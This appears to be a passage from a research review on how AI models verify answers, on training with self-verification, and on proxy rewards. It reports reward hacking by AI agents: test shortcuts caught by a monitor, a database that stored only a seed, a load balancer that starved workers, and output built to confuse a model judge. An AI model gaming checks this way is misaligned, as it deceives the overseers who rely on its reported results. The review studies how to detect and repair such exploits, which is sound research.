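In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could tell whether a proposed cure was right before they could name it themselves, though with enough training their ability to name it usually caught up. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to name the cure collapsed, while the ability to recognize it declined more slowly.

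Large commercial models show a similar pattern on real facts. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right final score for about half of a sample of basketball games from around 2013. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the earlier null result arose because the models had seen the trivia facts often enough for both abilities to converge. But even the best of Song's models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, which seems to count against this explanation. It may matter more that the researchers supplied the wrong basketball scores, whereas Song's models judged their own wrong answers. A model that misremembers a score will tend to approve that same wrong score when checking it.

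Learned recognition can also go out of date. Davidson and colleagues trained models on an invented fact, then on a new version that replaced it. The models gave only the new answer but accepted both versions as true, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. A coding agent that relied on memory to check the name of a library function could similarly approve both the current name and the one it replaced.

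### Training a model to judge its own answers

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards final answers matching the known ones. In *FABSVer* (2026), this kind of training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on reasoning tests from 1.1% to 24.0%, but its self-verification score reached only 26.8%. A method that trained both problem-solving and self-verification raised that score to 79.8%.

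Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tried the reverse and trained models only to judge. They used three Qwen2.5 models and about 17,000 math problems. Each of the 1,000 training steps worked as follows:

1. The model answers 128 problems, eight times each.
2. A program compares every final answer with a reference answer and labels it right or wrong.
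3. The program discards malformed and overlong answers, along with problems the model never got right. From the rest it picks 128 answers, spread over many problems, half right and half wrong. Without this balance, the model could do well early in training by calling everything wrong.
4. The model sees a problem with one of its own answers and gives eight separate verdicts.
5. Each verdict that matches the label earns a reward.

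The update then compares each verdict's reward $r$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its group of eight:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, with no reward for solving a problem. If six of the eight verdicts match, then $\mu = 0.75$ and $\sigma \approx 0.43$, so each matching verdict gets $A \approx +0.58$ and each of the others gets $-1.73$. Training then makes the reasoning behind each matching verdict slightly more likely and the reasoning behind each mismatch much less likely.

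For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same models for 1,000 steps in the ordinary way, rewarding only right answers. The table shows the average share of problems solved on six math benchmarks, the average answer length in tokens (word fragments), and how often each model correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model size | Trained to | Problems solved | Tokens per answer | Correct verdicts |
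|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | Solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3 billion | Judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | Solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7 billion | Judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Surprisingly, models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and with much shorter answers. Chen and colleagues think the training taught the models to notice when their own reasoning was going wrong. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions and asked the models to continue. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge recovered clearly more often than the one trained to solve.

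Some of the results are weaker than they look. Ordinary training helped the smallest model only a little, so beating it shows little. With answers chosen by majority vote, the model scored 52.2% on one benchmark untrained, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to judge. On AIME 2025, a hard contest, the largest model did much worse after learning to judge (11.7%) than after learning to solve (18.1%). The version trained to judge was also barely better at judging, and it still misjudged about three solutions in ten, which is far too many for a check that decides whether to accept work.

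Combining the two kinds of training seems to work better. Alternating between them brought the largest model to 40.3%, its best average. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model for competitive programming first learned to verify solutions and then to write them. Accuracy leveled off at about 0.33 without the verification stage but reached about 0.38 with it, for a similar amount of reasoning, and kept improving when the researchers allowed longer answers.

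The most impressive example comes from proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, where there is no final number to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct, even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. So they trained the model to write an honest assessment after each proof. If the verifier gives the proof a score $s$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, the model's own assessment gives $s'$, and $m$ rates how well founded the assessment is, the reward for correctly formatted work is

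$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

A worthless proof earns 0 if the model rates it perfect and 0.24 if the model accurately describes the proof's flaws. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing problems before it finishes.

The resulting model used a great deal of computation to write proofs and check them itself, running up to 64 checks on each. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final proofs. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

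### An outside check that acted earlier

Chen and colleagues did use ground-truth answers in training. A program labeled the model's attempts by comparing them with reference solutions, making about a million comparisons over 1,000 steps. Shao and colleagues started with proofs that mathematicians had scored. Their last two rounds of training used only automatic labels, but these came from verifiers that had learned from the mathematicians' scores. For code, *$V_1$* (2026) jointly trained a model to write and verify programs, using rewards from running the programs on ground-truth tests.

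The outside check therefore took place during training. Each comparison with a reference answer slightly changed the model's parameters, and the model keeps the resulting behavior when reference answers are no longer available. As this view predicts, a self-verifying model can then catch a mistake without an external checker, though it learned to do so from those comparisons.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) shows the transfer directly. The paper trained a model in a loop where a fixed verifier criticized each attempt, the model revised it, and the reward depended only on whether the final version was correct. The model's first attempts improved, even with no verifier present, although it could have learned to submit careless first drafts and wait for the criticism.

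If models absorb checking in this way, a separate round of self-checking should add less, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that newer reasoning models gained very little from filtering their own answers, while older models gained more. This seems to contradict the growth with compute that Song and colleagues found, but Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These counts are weak evidence, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything. Other experiments test whether reviewing its own work helps a model in use.

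Much of this is compatible with the position of Kambhampati and colleagues, who describe such training as moving the verifier's signal into the model. They would still point out that a learned judge offers no guarantee. Training also can't store the state of the case at hand. A model that has learned from a million test results may predict well whether a patch to Django will pass, but the patch and perhaps the repository are new, so only running the tests shows whether it does.

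### Training without outside labels

A stronger version of the view is that models can learn from their own verdicts without any outside labels. He, Zuo and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). In one, the model answers each problem several times and is rewarded for answers that match the majority. At first this worked at least as well as training with true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The collapse still came after about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings they found.

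The mathematics explains why. If a share $p$ of the model's attempts gives the majority answer, a full update moves that share to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behavior. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction, and the formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. Training of this kind makes a model more certain of what it already tends to say. That helps as long as its first inclination is usually right.

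Song and colleagues saw a related limit when they repeatedly trained models on answers the models had accepted. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied, probably because the models settled on some wrong ones. The answers didn't become less varied with ground-truth labels.

Explicit checking does better than voting when the check is easy. He and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The verdicts became less reliable around step 200, as the model began to earn reward from its own lenient verdicts, but they recovered and the model kept improving. An instruction-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Checking a Countdown answer takes only simple arithmetic, however,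 and leniency is harder to control in other tasks. When one network both writes and judges the answers, training can raise the reward by making the judge more permissive. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) counters this partly by continuing to train the judge on labeled examples, which reintroduces some outside information.

*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports gains from training models on data they generated and verified themselves. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved by 4.6 points in math, 2.7 in science and 5.0 in coding. But as He and colleagues note, Qwen3's developers had already trained the series on problems with checkable answers, so those earlier checks may have influenced the model's verdicts on its own data.

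*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels did not change the direction of training, because scattered mistakes average out. This explains why a model can often learn almost as well from its own imperfect labels as from true ones. These labels should fail when the model repeats the same error across many answers, as with a widely held misconception, because its votes would then confirm the error.

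## The view that every check is an incomplete stand-in for what people want

External critics and models trained on reference answers both depend on someone having defined what a correct answer is. A third group of researchers thinks defining this has become harder than producing the answer. Coding agents can now write elaborate programs with little effort, and checking whether a program does what its users wanted is often harder.

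Alibaba's Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that what people want from a program, or their intent, can't be measured directly. Tests, scoring rubrics and model judges measure something close to it, so each is a *proxy*. People also can't write their intent down in full, because they often notice a missing requirement only when they see a program that violates it.

### How training widens the difference

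A proxy can work well until developers train a model on it. Training makes passing attempts more common, whatever the reason they passed. Suppose a share $s$ of a model's attempts use a shortcut that always passes, while honest attempts pass with probability $q$. If each round of training makes the two approaches more or less common in proportion to how often they pass, then

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

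With $q = 0.5$, a shortcut that starts in 1% of attempts reaches 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten. Real training is more complicated, but the formula shows why a rare exploit can take over, and why this happens fastest on hard tasks, where honest attempts seldom pass.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured this effect directly by training models with 4 billion parameters on deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact verifier scored every attempt in the background. Training on one verifier that accepted answers too easily produced a lower true score than training on exact rewards in every repetition, and a second flawed verifier lowered the score further. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training on a fixed, imperfect verifier raises the reward while making answers less correct.

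A fixed check can also become less accurate as the answers it grades change. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

The team also appeals to Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of behavior for every possible program. This adds little to the argument, because the theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular program correct. It also applies to properties already defined precisely, whereas the team's main concern is that people can't define what they want.

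### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

*The Verification Horizon* evaluates training signals on three qualities. *Scalability* is whether developers can produce the signal cheaply enough for training. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent it reflects. *Robustness* is whether it stays accurate on unusual inputs and when a model is learning to score well on it.

Unit tests are inexpensive to run and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what users want. Model judges are also inexpensive and can assess things that are hard to test, such as whether a web page looks right, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers understand the purpose of the work and are hard to fool, but they can't judge as many outputs as training requires.

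These ratings are rough. In the team's own experiments, agents got around unit tests on a large scale, and a busy expert can miss what a patch leaves out. Still, the scheme explains why the team used four kinds of reward, each for work that was hard to judge with the previous one.

### Rewarding code that passes tests

For bug fixes, the team builds tasks from GitHub much as SWE-bench does. The tests can detect the developers' fix, but they may not match the instructions. One task's entire instruction was "do-while loop", but its tests also required an operator that the instruction didn't mention. Another task asked for code to delete a dataset, and its tests required the output message to include the original developer's typo.

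To find such tasks, the team built an agent that explores each repository and judges whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. Measured against human labels, the best version's judgments of whether the tests matched had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 81%. Training only on tasks that passed this filter improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks the model never solved were more often defective by the filter's judgments, so some may have seemed hard only because they were broken.

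Even with good tasks, a model can pass the tests by taking a shortcut instead of doing the intended debugging. The team had already closed the leaks it knew about, and for most kinds of shortcut, the attempts that used them passed less often than average. But attempts that used one kind, about 4% of the total, passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

The team therefore added a monitor that examines the whole record of an attempt, including commands, network access and edits. If the record matches a known suspicious pattern, the model receives a penalty. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searches recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list of patterns.

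In the table, a "clean" pass did not trigger the monitor and a "hacked" pass did. The last column adds the two. Each cell gives two percentages of attempts, first for a model trained without the monitor and then for one trained with it.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5 → 65.0 | 41.4 → 0.7 | 77.8 → 65.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7 → 66.3 | 23.8 → 0.8 | 74.5 → 67.2 |
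| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4 → 50.3 | 20.6 → 0.1 | 54.0 → 50.4 |
| Average | 40.22 → 60.53 | 28.57 → 0.56 | 68.8 → 61.1 |

The monitored model passed the tests less often on all three benchmarks. A developer looking only at test results would have preferred the other model, even though more than a quarter of its attempts passed with the help of a suspected shortcut. This is probably the team's best evidence that a test suite can become a misleading measure of progress.

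These gains come from the monitor, since the team tested the task filter separately on a different version of the model. The clean rate depends on the monitor's judgement, so passes that use a shortcut the monitor doesn't recognize count as clean. The increase of 20 percentage points may overstate how much better the model became at fixing bugs, because the unmonitored model might have been able to fix some of the bugs for which it took a shortcut.

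### Judging web pages by using them

A web page can run without errors and still have a broken menu or an ugly layout. The team first tried a static judge, a model that reads the code and looks at screenshots, then scores the page against a checklist averaging about 26 items. Its ranking of eight models correlated closely with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91). But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, and training relies on verdicts about individual pages. Models trained on static judges also learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code.

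The replacement judges the page by testing it in use. A model reads the page's structure and the checklist, then writes a full list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens. A judge model then scores the code and frames from the recording against the checklist. Planning all the actions at once takes fewer model calls than deciding each one after seeing the result of the last, but the planner can't react to anything unexpected.

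When the team used this judge as a training reward, scores on test tasks were higher than with the static judges, and the code stayed about the same length. In another experiment, the model wrote four versions of each page and then trained on those the judge preferred. Its score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. The team's repeated runs with other models varied by up to 30 rating points, so the 36-point benchmark gain is not far above the noise. The team also doesn't report results from training on randomly chosen pages, so it is hard to say how much the judge contributed.

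### Learning from users' reactions

The team calls users the most faithful verifiers, because the intent is theirs. It collected about 125,000 working conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. Engineers rarely gave scores, but their next message often showed what they thought of the work. "No, revert it" is a rejection, and a new request may mean the last result was acceptable. A model labeled 20% of the replies negative, 3.5% positive and the rest neutral.

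Removing the rejected work from the training data lowered the model's average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because rejected work still contains a lot of useful code. Keeping the rejected work but giving it slightly less weight raised the average to 44.4%.

A third method pushes the model away from what users rejected. For a stretch of output $S$ that a user approved or rejected, it computes

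$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)\bigr],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability that the model now gives to token $y_t$ in its context, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)$ is the probability before this training. A positive $r$ means that the stretch has become more likely. Training raises $r$ for approved stretches and lowers it for rejected ones, measured against a running average, and treats neutral stretches as ordinary examples to learn from.

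This method did best on all five benchmarks the team tried. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same conversations. On an internal benchmark, its score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

The "user as verifier" signal is indirect because a model interprets each reply, and its mistakes enter the training data. Users can also object only to faults they notice, and half of these conversations ended within three exchanges, so subtle bugs had little time to appear.

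### An agent that evaluates whole projects

The fourth reward is for tasks in which an agent writes a complete software project from a description. Good solutions may be organized completely differently, so tests written in advance can't cover the faults of each. The team has an evaluating agent turn the description into a checklist, inspect the project, write and run its own tests, and give an overall score.

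The team tested the evaluator on 104 projects that came with test suites, having it choose the best of up to four attempts at each. With the first improved set of instructions, it chose the attempt with the highest test score 57.9% of the time. Early versions sometimes judged code only by reading it. Others repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failing tests. Better instructions raised the figure to 67.4%, but a longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

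The team then used the evaluator to select training data. The model scored 11.4 before training, 23.5 after training on about 9,100 projects that the evaluator had approved, and 21.6 after training on the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 projects without the evaluator raised the score to 24.8. Selecting projects with the evaluator therefore gave a better result from the same amount of data, but most of the improvement came from the data itself.

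### The database that stored nothing

A database experiment shows that a program can pass a sensible test and still be useless. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had agents write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. They chose them partly because the correctness check is simple. A request for a key must return the last value saved under it, and they expected this to leave an agent little room to cheat.

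After about twelve rounds without progress, the reported speed jumped about sixfold. A human reviewer found the gain surprising and read the code. The agent had noticed that the benchmark generated its values from the key and a small seed, so its program kept only the seed and recalculated each value on request. The program passed because every answer was correct, but it would have been useless to anyone who needed to store their own data.

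Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the researchers, told this story at a recent AI conference, as Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, reports. With Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, he uses it to separate two problems. An evaluator $E$ checks a program $P$ against written requirements $R$, under a model $M$ of the conditions in which the program will run. ("Model" here means a description of the environment.) The agent revises $P$ until

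$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}.$$

The *requirement gap* is the difference between $R$ and what people want. In this case, nobody had written down that a database must keep whatever values its users give it. The *model gap* is the difference between $M$ and the real world. The benchmark used predictable values, while real users' data can't be recalculated from a seed.

Fixing one gap doesn't necessarily fix the other. Random test values would have exposed this particular program, but the requirements would still have lacked a rule that values must survive a restart. Liu and colleagues recommend both unpredictable values and tests that restart the program.

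Other failures involve only one gap. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program that was meant to spread work evenly among parts of an AI system but improved its score by sending some parts no work. The test conditions were realistic enough, but the requirements didn't include a rule that every part must receive work. The case of the block that was too heavy for the robot hand involves a model gap, because the domain file left out a fact about the world.

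They distinguish both from an *evaluation gap*, in which the evaluator fails to enforce a written requirement. The username tests had this gap because Grosse stated the rule in a bug report, but the tests didn't include a newline case. More tests can narrow an evaluation gap, and a sound proof can close it for a given $R$ and $M$, but a proof can't show that $R$ and $M$ were the right things to check against.

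According to Krentsel and colleagues, nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed. People learn what they want as they use a system. A company might not realize that refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out its first four-figure one. A more detailed description of the world still leaves things out, and the world keeps changing. Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for tightly bounded problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where someone can state the whole requirement and cover all 65,536 pairs of inputs. But even there, the proof wouldn't cover the circuit's power use or how it behaves when hot.

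For the same reason, additional reviewing agents may find ordinary bugs but can all miss the same omission if they work from the same requirements and test conditions. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion and relies on human approval to address the requirement gap and on evidence from the running system to address the model gap.

### Can an imperfect check still guide progress?

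One reply is that an incomplete check can still be useful. Training needs a signal that points in roughly the right direction, and developers can repair the check when they find where it fails.

Random errors do surprisingly little harm, as the earlier experiments with flipped labels suggested. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs and reversed the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. Reversing a group's results also reverses its training signal $A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average signal is

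$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At $p = 0.2$, 60% of the signal remains, and it still points in the right direction. An 8-billion-parameter model finished within one percentage point of the result with correct rewards, though the uncertainty ranged from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

But Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, so a model had no consistent error to exploit. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier's errors are consistent matters more than how often it is wrong. In one set of arithmetic experiments in their survey, the verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

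The reply therefore depends on whether developers can find and fix exploitable errors quickly enough. The Qwen experiments offer some evidence that they can. When the team kept updating its monitor, hacked passes almost disappeared and clean passes rose. Replacing the static web judge stopped models from padding their code, and four rounds of changes made the project evaluator more accurate. Each of these checks was good enough to improve a model despite being incomplete.

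However, the team didn't compare its monitor with one whose list of patterns stayed fixed, so the results don't show that the updates made the difference. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, provide a closer test. They let the model keep the reward from an exploit and repaired the faulty check while training continued. Across 20 training experiments, this cut reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of new tasks that the model solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Repairing checks during training also worked better than repairing them only beforehand or penalizing the model as the Qwen Team did. Lu, Mao and colleagues argue that penalties leave the flaw in place and teach the model to hide that it is exploiting it.

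A small repair to a check is sometimes enough. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for agents, reports that a model in training learned to write strings of complicated code that confused the model judge. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped the problem.

Liu and colleagues gave their database system an auditor, an agent that periodically reads the code, looks for shortcuts and writes tests to block them. It caught several, and the resulting databases outperformed the best existing ones on all 18 specifications tested. But the researchers still found serious faults when they examined the finished programs for real-world use. None of the programs reclaimed old storage space, because the benchmark ran for only 30 seconds and the space never ran out. One silently overwrote old data, and another could drop new data in a situation described in a code comment as "extremely rare".

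## Whether a model learns anything by reviewing its own answer

The auditor in the database experiment caught shortcuts by reading code, which the agent that wrote the code could also have done. According to an argument from information theory that works for some tasks but not others, the agent would have learned nothing by rereading its code, because it had already seen all the information available to it. The difference between these tasks explains much of the conflicting evidence about self-correction.

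### How a verdict changes the odds

Let $C$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let $Z$ be everything the checker can observe, and let $V$ be its verdict. Suppose the checker accepts a correct answer with probability $\beta$ and a wrong one with probability $\alpha$. Applying Bayes' rule to each case and dividing one result by the other gives

$$\frac{P(C=1\mid \text{accept})}{P(C=0\mid \text{accept})} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P(C=1)}{P(C=0)}.$$

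An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by $\Lambda = \beta/\alpha$, the *likelihood ratio*. A rejection multiplies them by $(1-\beta)/(1-\alpha)$. When a model judges its own answers, the generation-verification gap is positive if and only if $\Lambda > 1$.

Suppose a patch has a 70% chance of working, and a test suite passes 95% of working patches and 5% of broken ones. A working patch is then 19 times as likely to pass as a broken one. This likelihood ratio of 19 means a pass raises the odds that the patch works from 7:3 to 133:3, or about 98%. A failure lowers the chance to about 11%. Approval from a checker that approves working and broken patches equally often, a ratio of 1, would leave the chance at 70%.

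*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a theory of reliable systems on this rule. If several checkers make independent errors, their ratios multiply. In one example, a solver is right 55% of the time and each checker has a ratio of 4. An answer that passes five independent checkers is then correct with probability 99.9%. If the five checkers always agree, they provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is 83%.

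### The limit on what a verdict can contain

The mutual information $I(C;V)$ measures, in bits, how much the verdict reduces uncertainty about correctness. The checker forms its verdict from what it observes, so $V$ depends on $C$ only through $Z$. The information that $Z$ and $V$ together hold about $C$ can be split up in two ways:

$$I(C;Z) + I(C;V\mid Z) = I(C;V) + I(C;Z\mid V).$$

For someone who already knows $Z$, the verdict adds nothing about $C$, so $I(C;V\mid Z) = 0$. Mutual information is never negative, so $I(C;Z\mid V) \ge 0$, and it follows that

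$$I(C;V) \le I(C;Z).$$

By the data-processing inequality, no amount of thinking about the evidence can produce a verdict with more information about correctness than the evidence had.

The limit matters when correctness depends on facts the model hasn't observed. In the Django example, System A wrote two test scripts that failed because the computer lacked Django's settings. If the same script were on two computers, one with the settings and one without, a model that had seen only the script would have the same evidence in both cases. It couldn't tell them apart by reviewing the script, however carefully it reasoned. Running the script produces a new observation $O$, which raises the limit to $I(C;Z,O)$.

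Aksu concludes that checks which reread the same evidence are redundant. This goes a little further than the theorem, which proves only that no number of such checks can beat the best decision the evidence allows. A model that occasionally makes arithmetic mistakes may fall well short of that decision, and several reviews could bring it closer.

Errors that every reviewer shares are a harder limit, and Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, gives a formula for them. Suppose a share $w$ of claims is wrong, and a share $c$ of those errors lies in a blind spot that all the critics have in common. If each of $m$ critics independently catches any other error with probability $s$, and every error caught gets fixed, the remaining share of wrong claims is

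$$w\,[\,c + (1-c)(1-s)^m\,].$$

With $w = 20\%$, $c = 30\%$ and $s = 50\%$, one critic reduces the error rate to 13% and five reduce it to 6.4%, but adding more critics can't bring it below 6%. Reducing it further requires shrinking the blind spot, for example with a tool, a different kind of critic or a person who knows the subject.

### When only computation is missing

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is $(6/(1/4)) \times 1$. The text alone determines whether this expression is correct, so $C$ is a function of $Z$ and $I(C;Z)$ equals the whole uncertainty about $C$. The inequality then allows a perfect verdict. A model that doubts its answer lacks only the result of a calculation it may be able to do.

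Ordinary information theory ignores the cost of calculating. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that includes it. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of prediction rules that an observer can actually use. The uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after seeing $X$ is the lowest average surprise that any of those rules achieves,

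$$H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\,[-\log f[X](Y)],$$

and the usable information is how much seeing $X$ reduces it:

$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a realistic $\mathcal{F}$, computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message encrypted with a known public key. To someone with unlimited computation, the encrypted and plain texts provide the same information about the sender's plans. But a person who can only read learns almost nothing from the encrypted text and a lot from the decrypted one.

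Processing can increase usable information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) calls this a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. Both papers accept that the inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information.

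Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use AlphaZero to show how much a program can learn from computation alone. It received no human games, only the rules of chess and a short learning algorithm, yet it learned to play better than any person. By the usual measures, it gained almost no information, just as mathematicians gain almost none when they derive theorems from axioms.

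Another of Finzi and colleagues' experiments shows why this doesn't guarantee that self-review will work. They trained language models to predict the result of applying a fixed rule 48 times to a row of 64 cells. The starting row always determined the result. The models quickly learned one rule, made slow but steady progress on another, and made no progress on a third. So a model can have all the information it needs to judge an answer and still be unable to judge it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model can.

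### GPT-4 as its own critic

The most detailed early experiments are those of Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 100 problems in each of four domains:

- the Game of 24, using problems that take people a relatively long time
- coloring small graphs with the fewest possible colors
- ordinary block-stacking
- block-stacking with the names replaced by unrelated words

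In the self-critique setup, GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate prompt asked the same model to check it. If the model approved the solution, the loop stopped. Otherwise, the next prompt included its criticism and all earlier attempts and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. A second setup replaced the self-check with a sound verifier: an algebra program for the Game of 24, a short loop over the links for graph coloring, and the plan validator VAL for the block-stacking problems. The verifier's feedback was either a bare "wrong", the first error, or every error. In a third setup, the same verifier checked repeated samples from the model, which received no feedback.

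The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Setup | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocks | Renamed blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Resampling, 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
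| Resampling, 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that self-critique makes results worse. The clearest case is graph coloring, where self-critique reduced the number of solved problems from 16 to 2. The drops in the Game of 24 and the renamed version of block-stacking were only a few problems out of 100 and could be due to chance. In ordinary block-stacking, self-critique raised the success rate from 40% to 55%, although a sound verifier did better.

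They also conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters. That fits three of the domains, where resampling did about as well as detailed criticism, but not ordinary block-stacking. There, the model solved 87% of the problems when told its first error and 60% when told only that its answer was wrong. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reported an earlier version of the experiment with a smaller difference, 86% against 74% on 50 problems.

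A sound verifier can still reject correct answers. In one published exchange, GPT-4 gave the solution $(6/(1/4)) \times 1$ on its third try but put a sentence of explanation before it. The verifier rejected the answer as malformed, presumably because it couldn't parse the sentence, and GPT-4 then gave several wrong answers.

### What GPT-4's approval was worth

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4's verdicts separately, on a mix of its own answers and answers they had constructed, such as a correct coloring with one mistake added. Their error counts give a likelihood ratio for each domain. The last column gives the ratio when they told GPT-4 to reason step by step before judging, but omits the renamed blocks because the published counts contain a misprint.

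| Domain | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio | Ratio, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 816 of 1,029 (79.3%) | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 7.6 | about 490 |
| Graph coloring | 5 of 118 (4.2%) | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 0.65 | 3.7 |
| Blocks | 131 of 155 (84.5%) | 64 of 345 (18.6%) | 4.6 | 10 |
| Renamed blocks | 3 of 103 (2.9%) | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 5.8 | – |

GPT-4's verdicts on graph colorings were probably close to worthless. It rejected 96% of correct colorings and 93% of wrong ones, so a rejection was barely informative. If a coloring had a 16% chance of being right, GPT-4's approval lowered that to about 11%. But GPT-4 approved only 30 colorings, so the true ratio of its approval rate for correct colorings to its rate for wrong ones could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.7.

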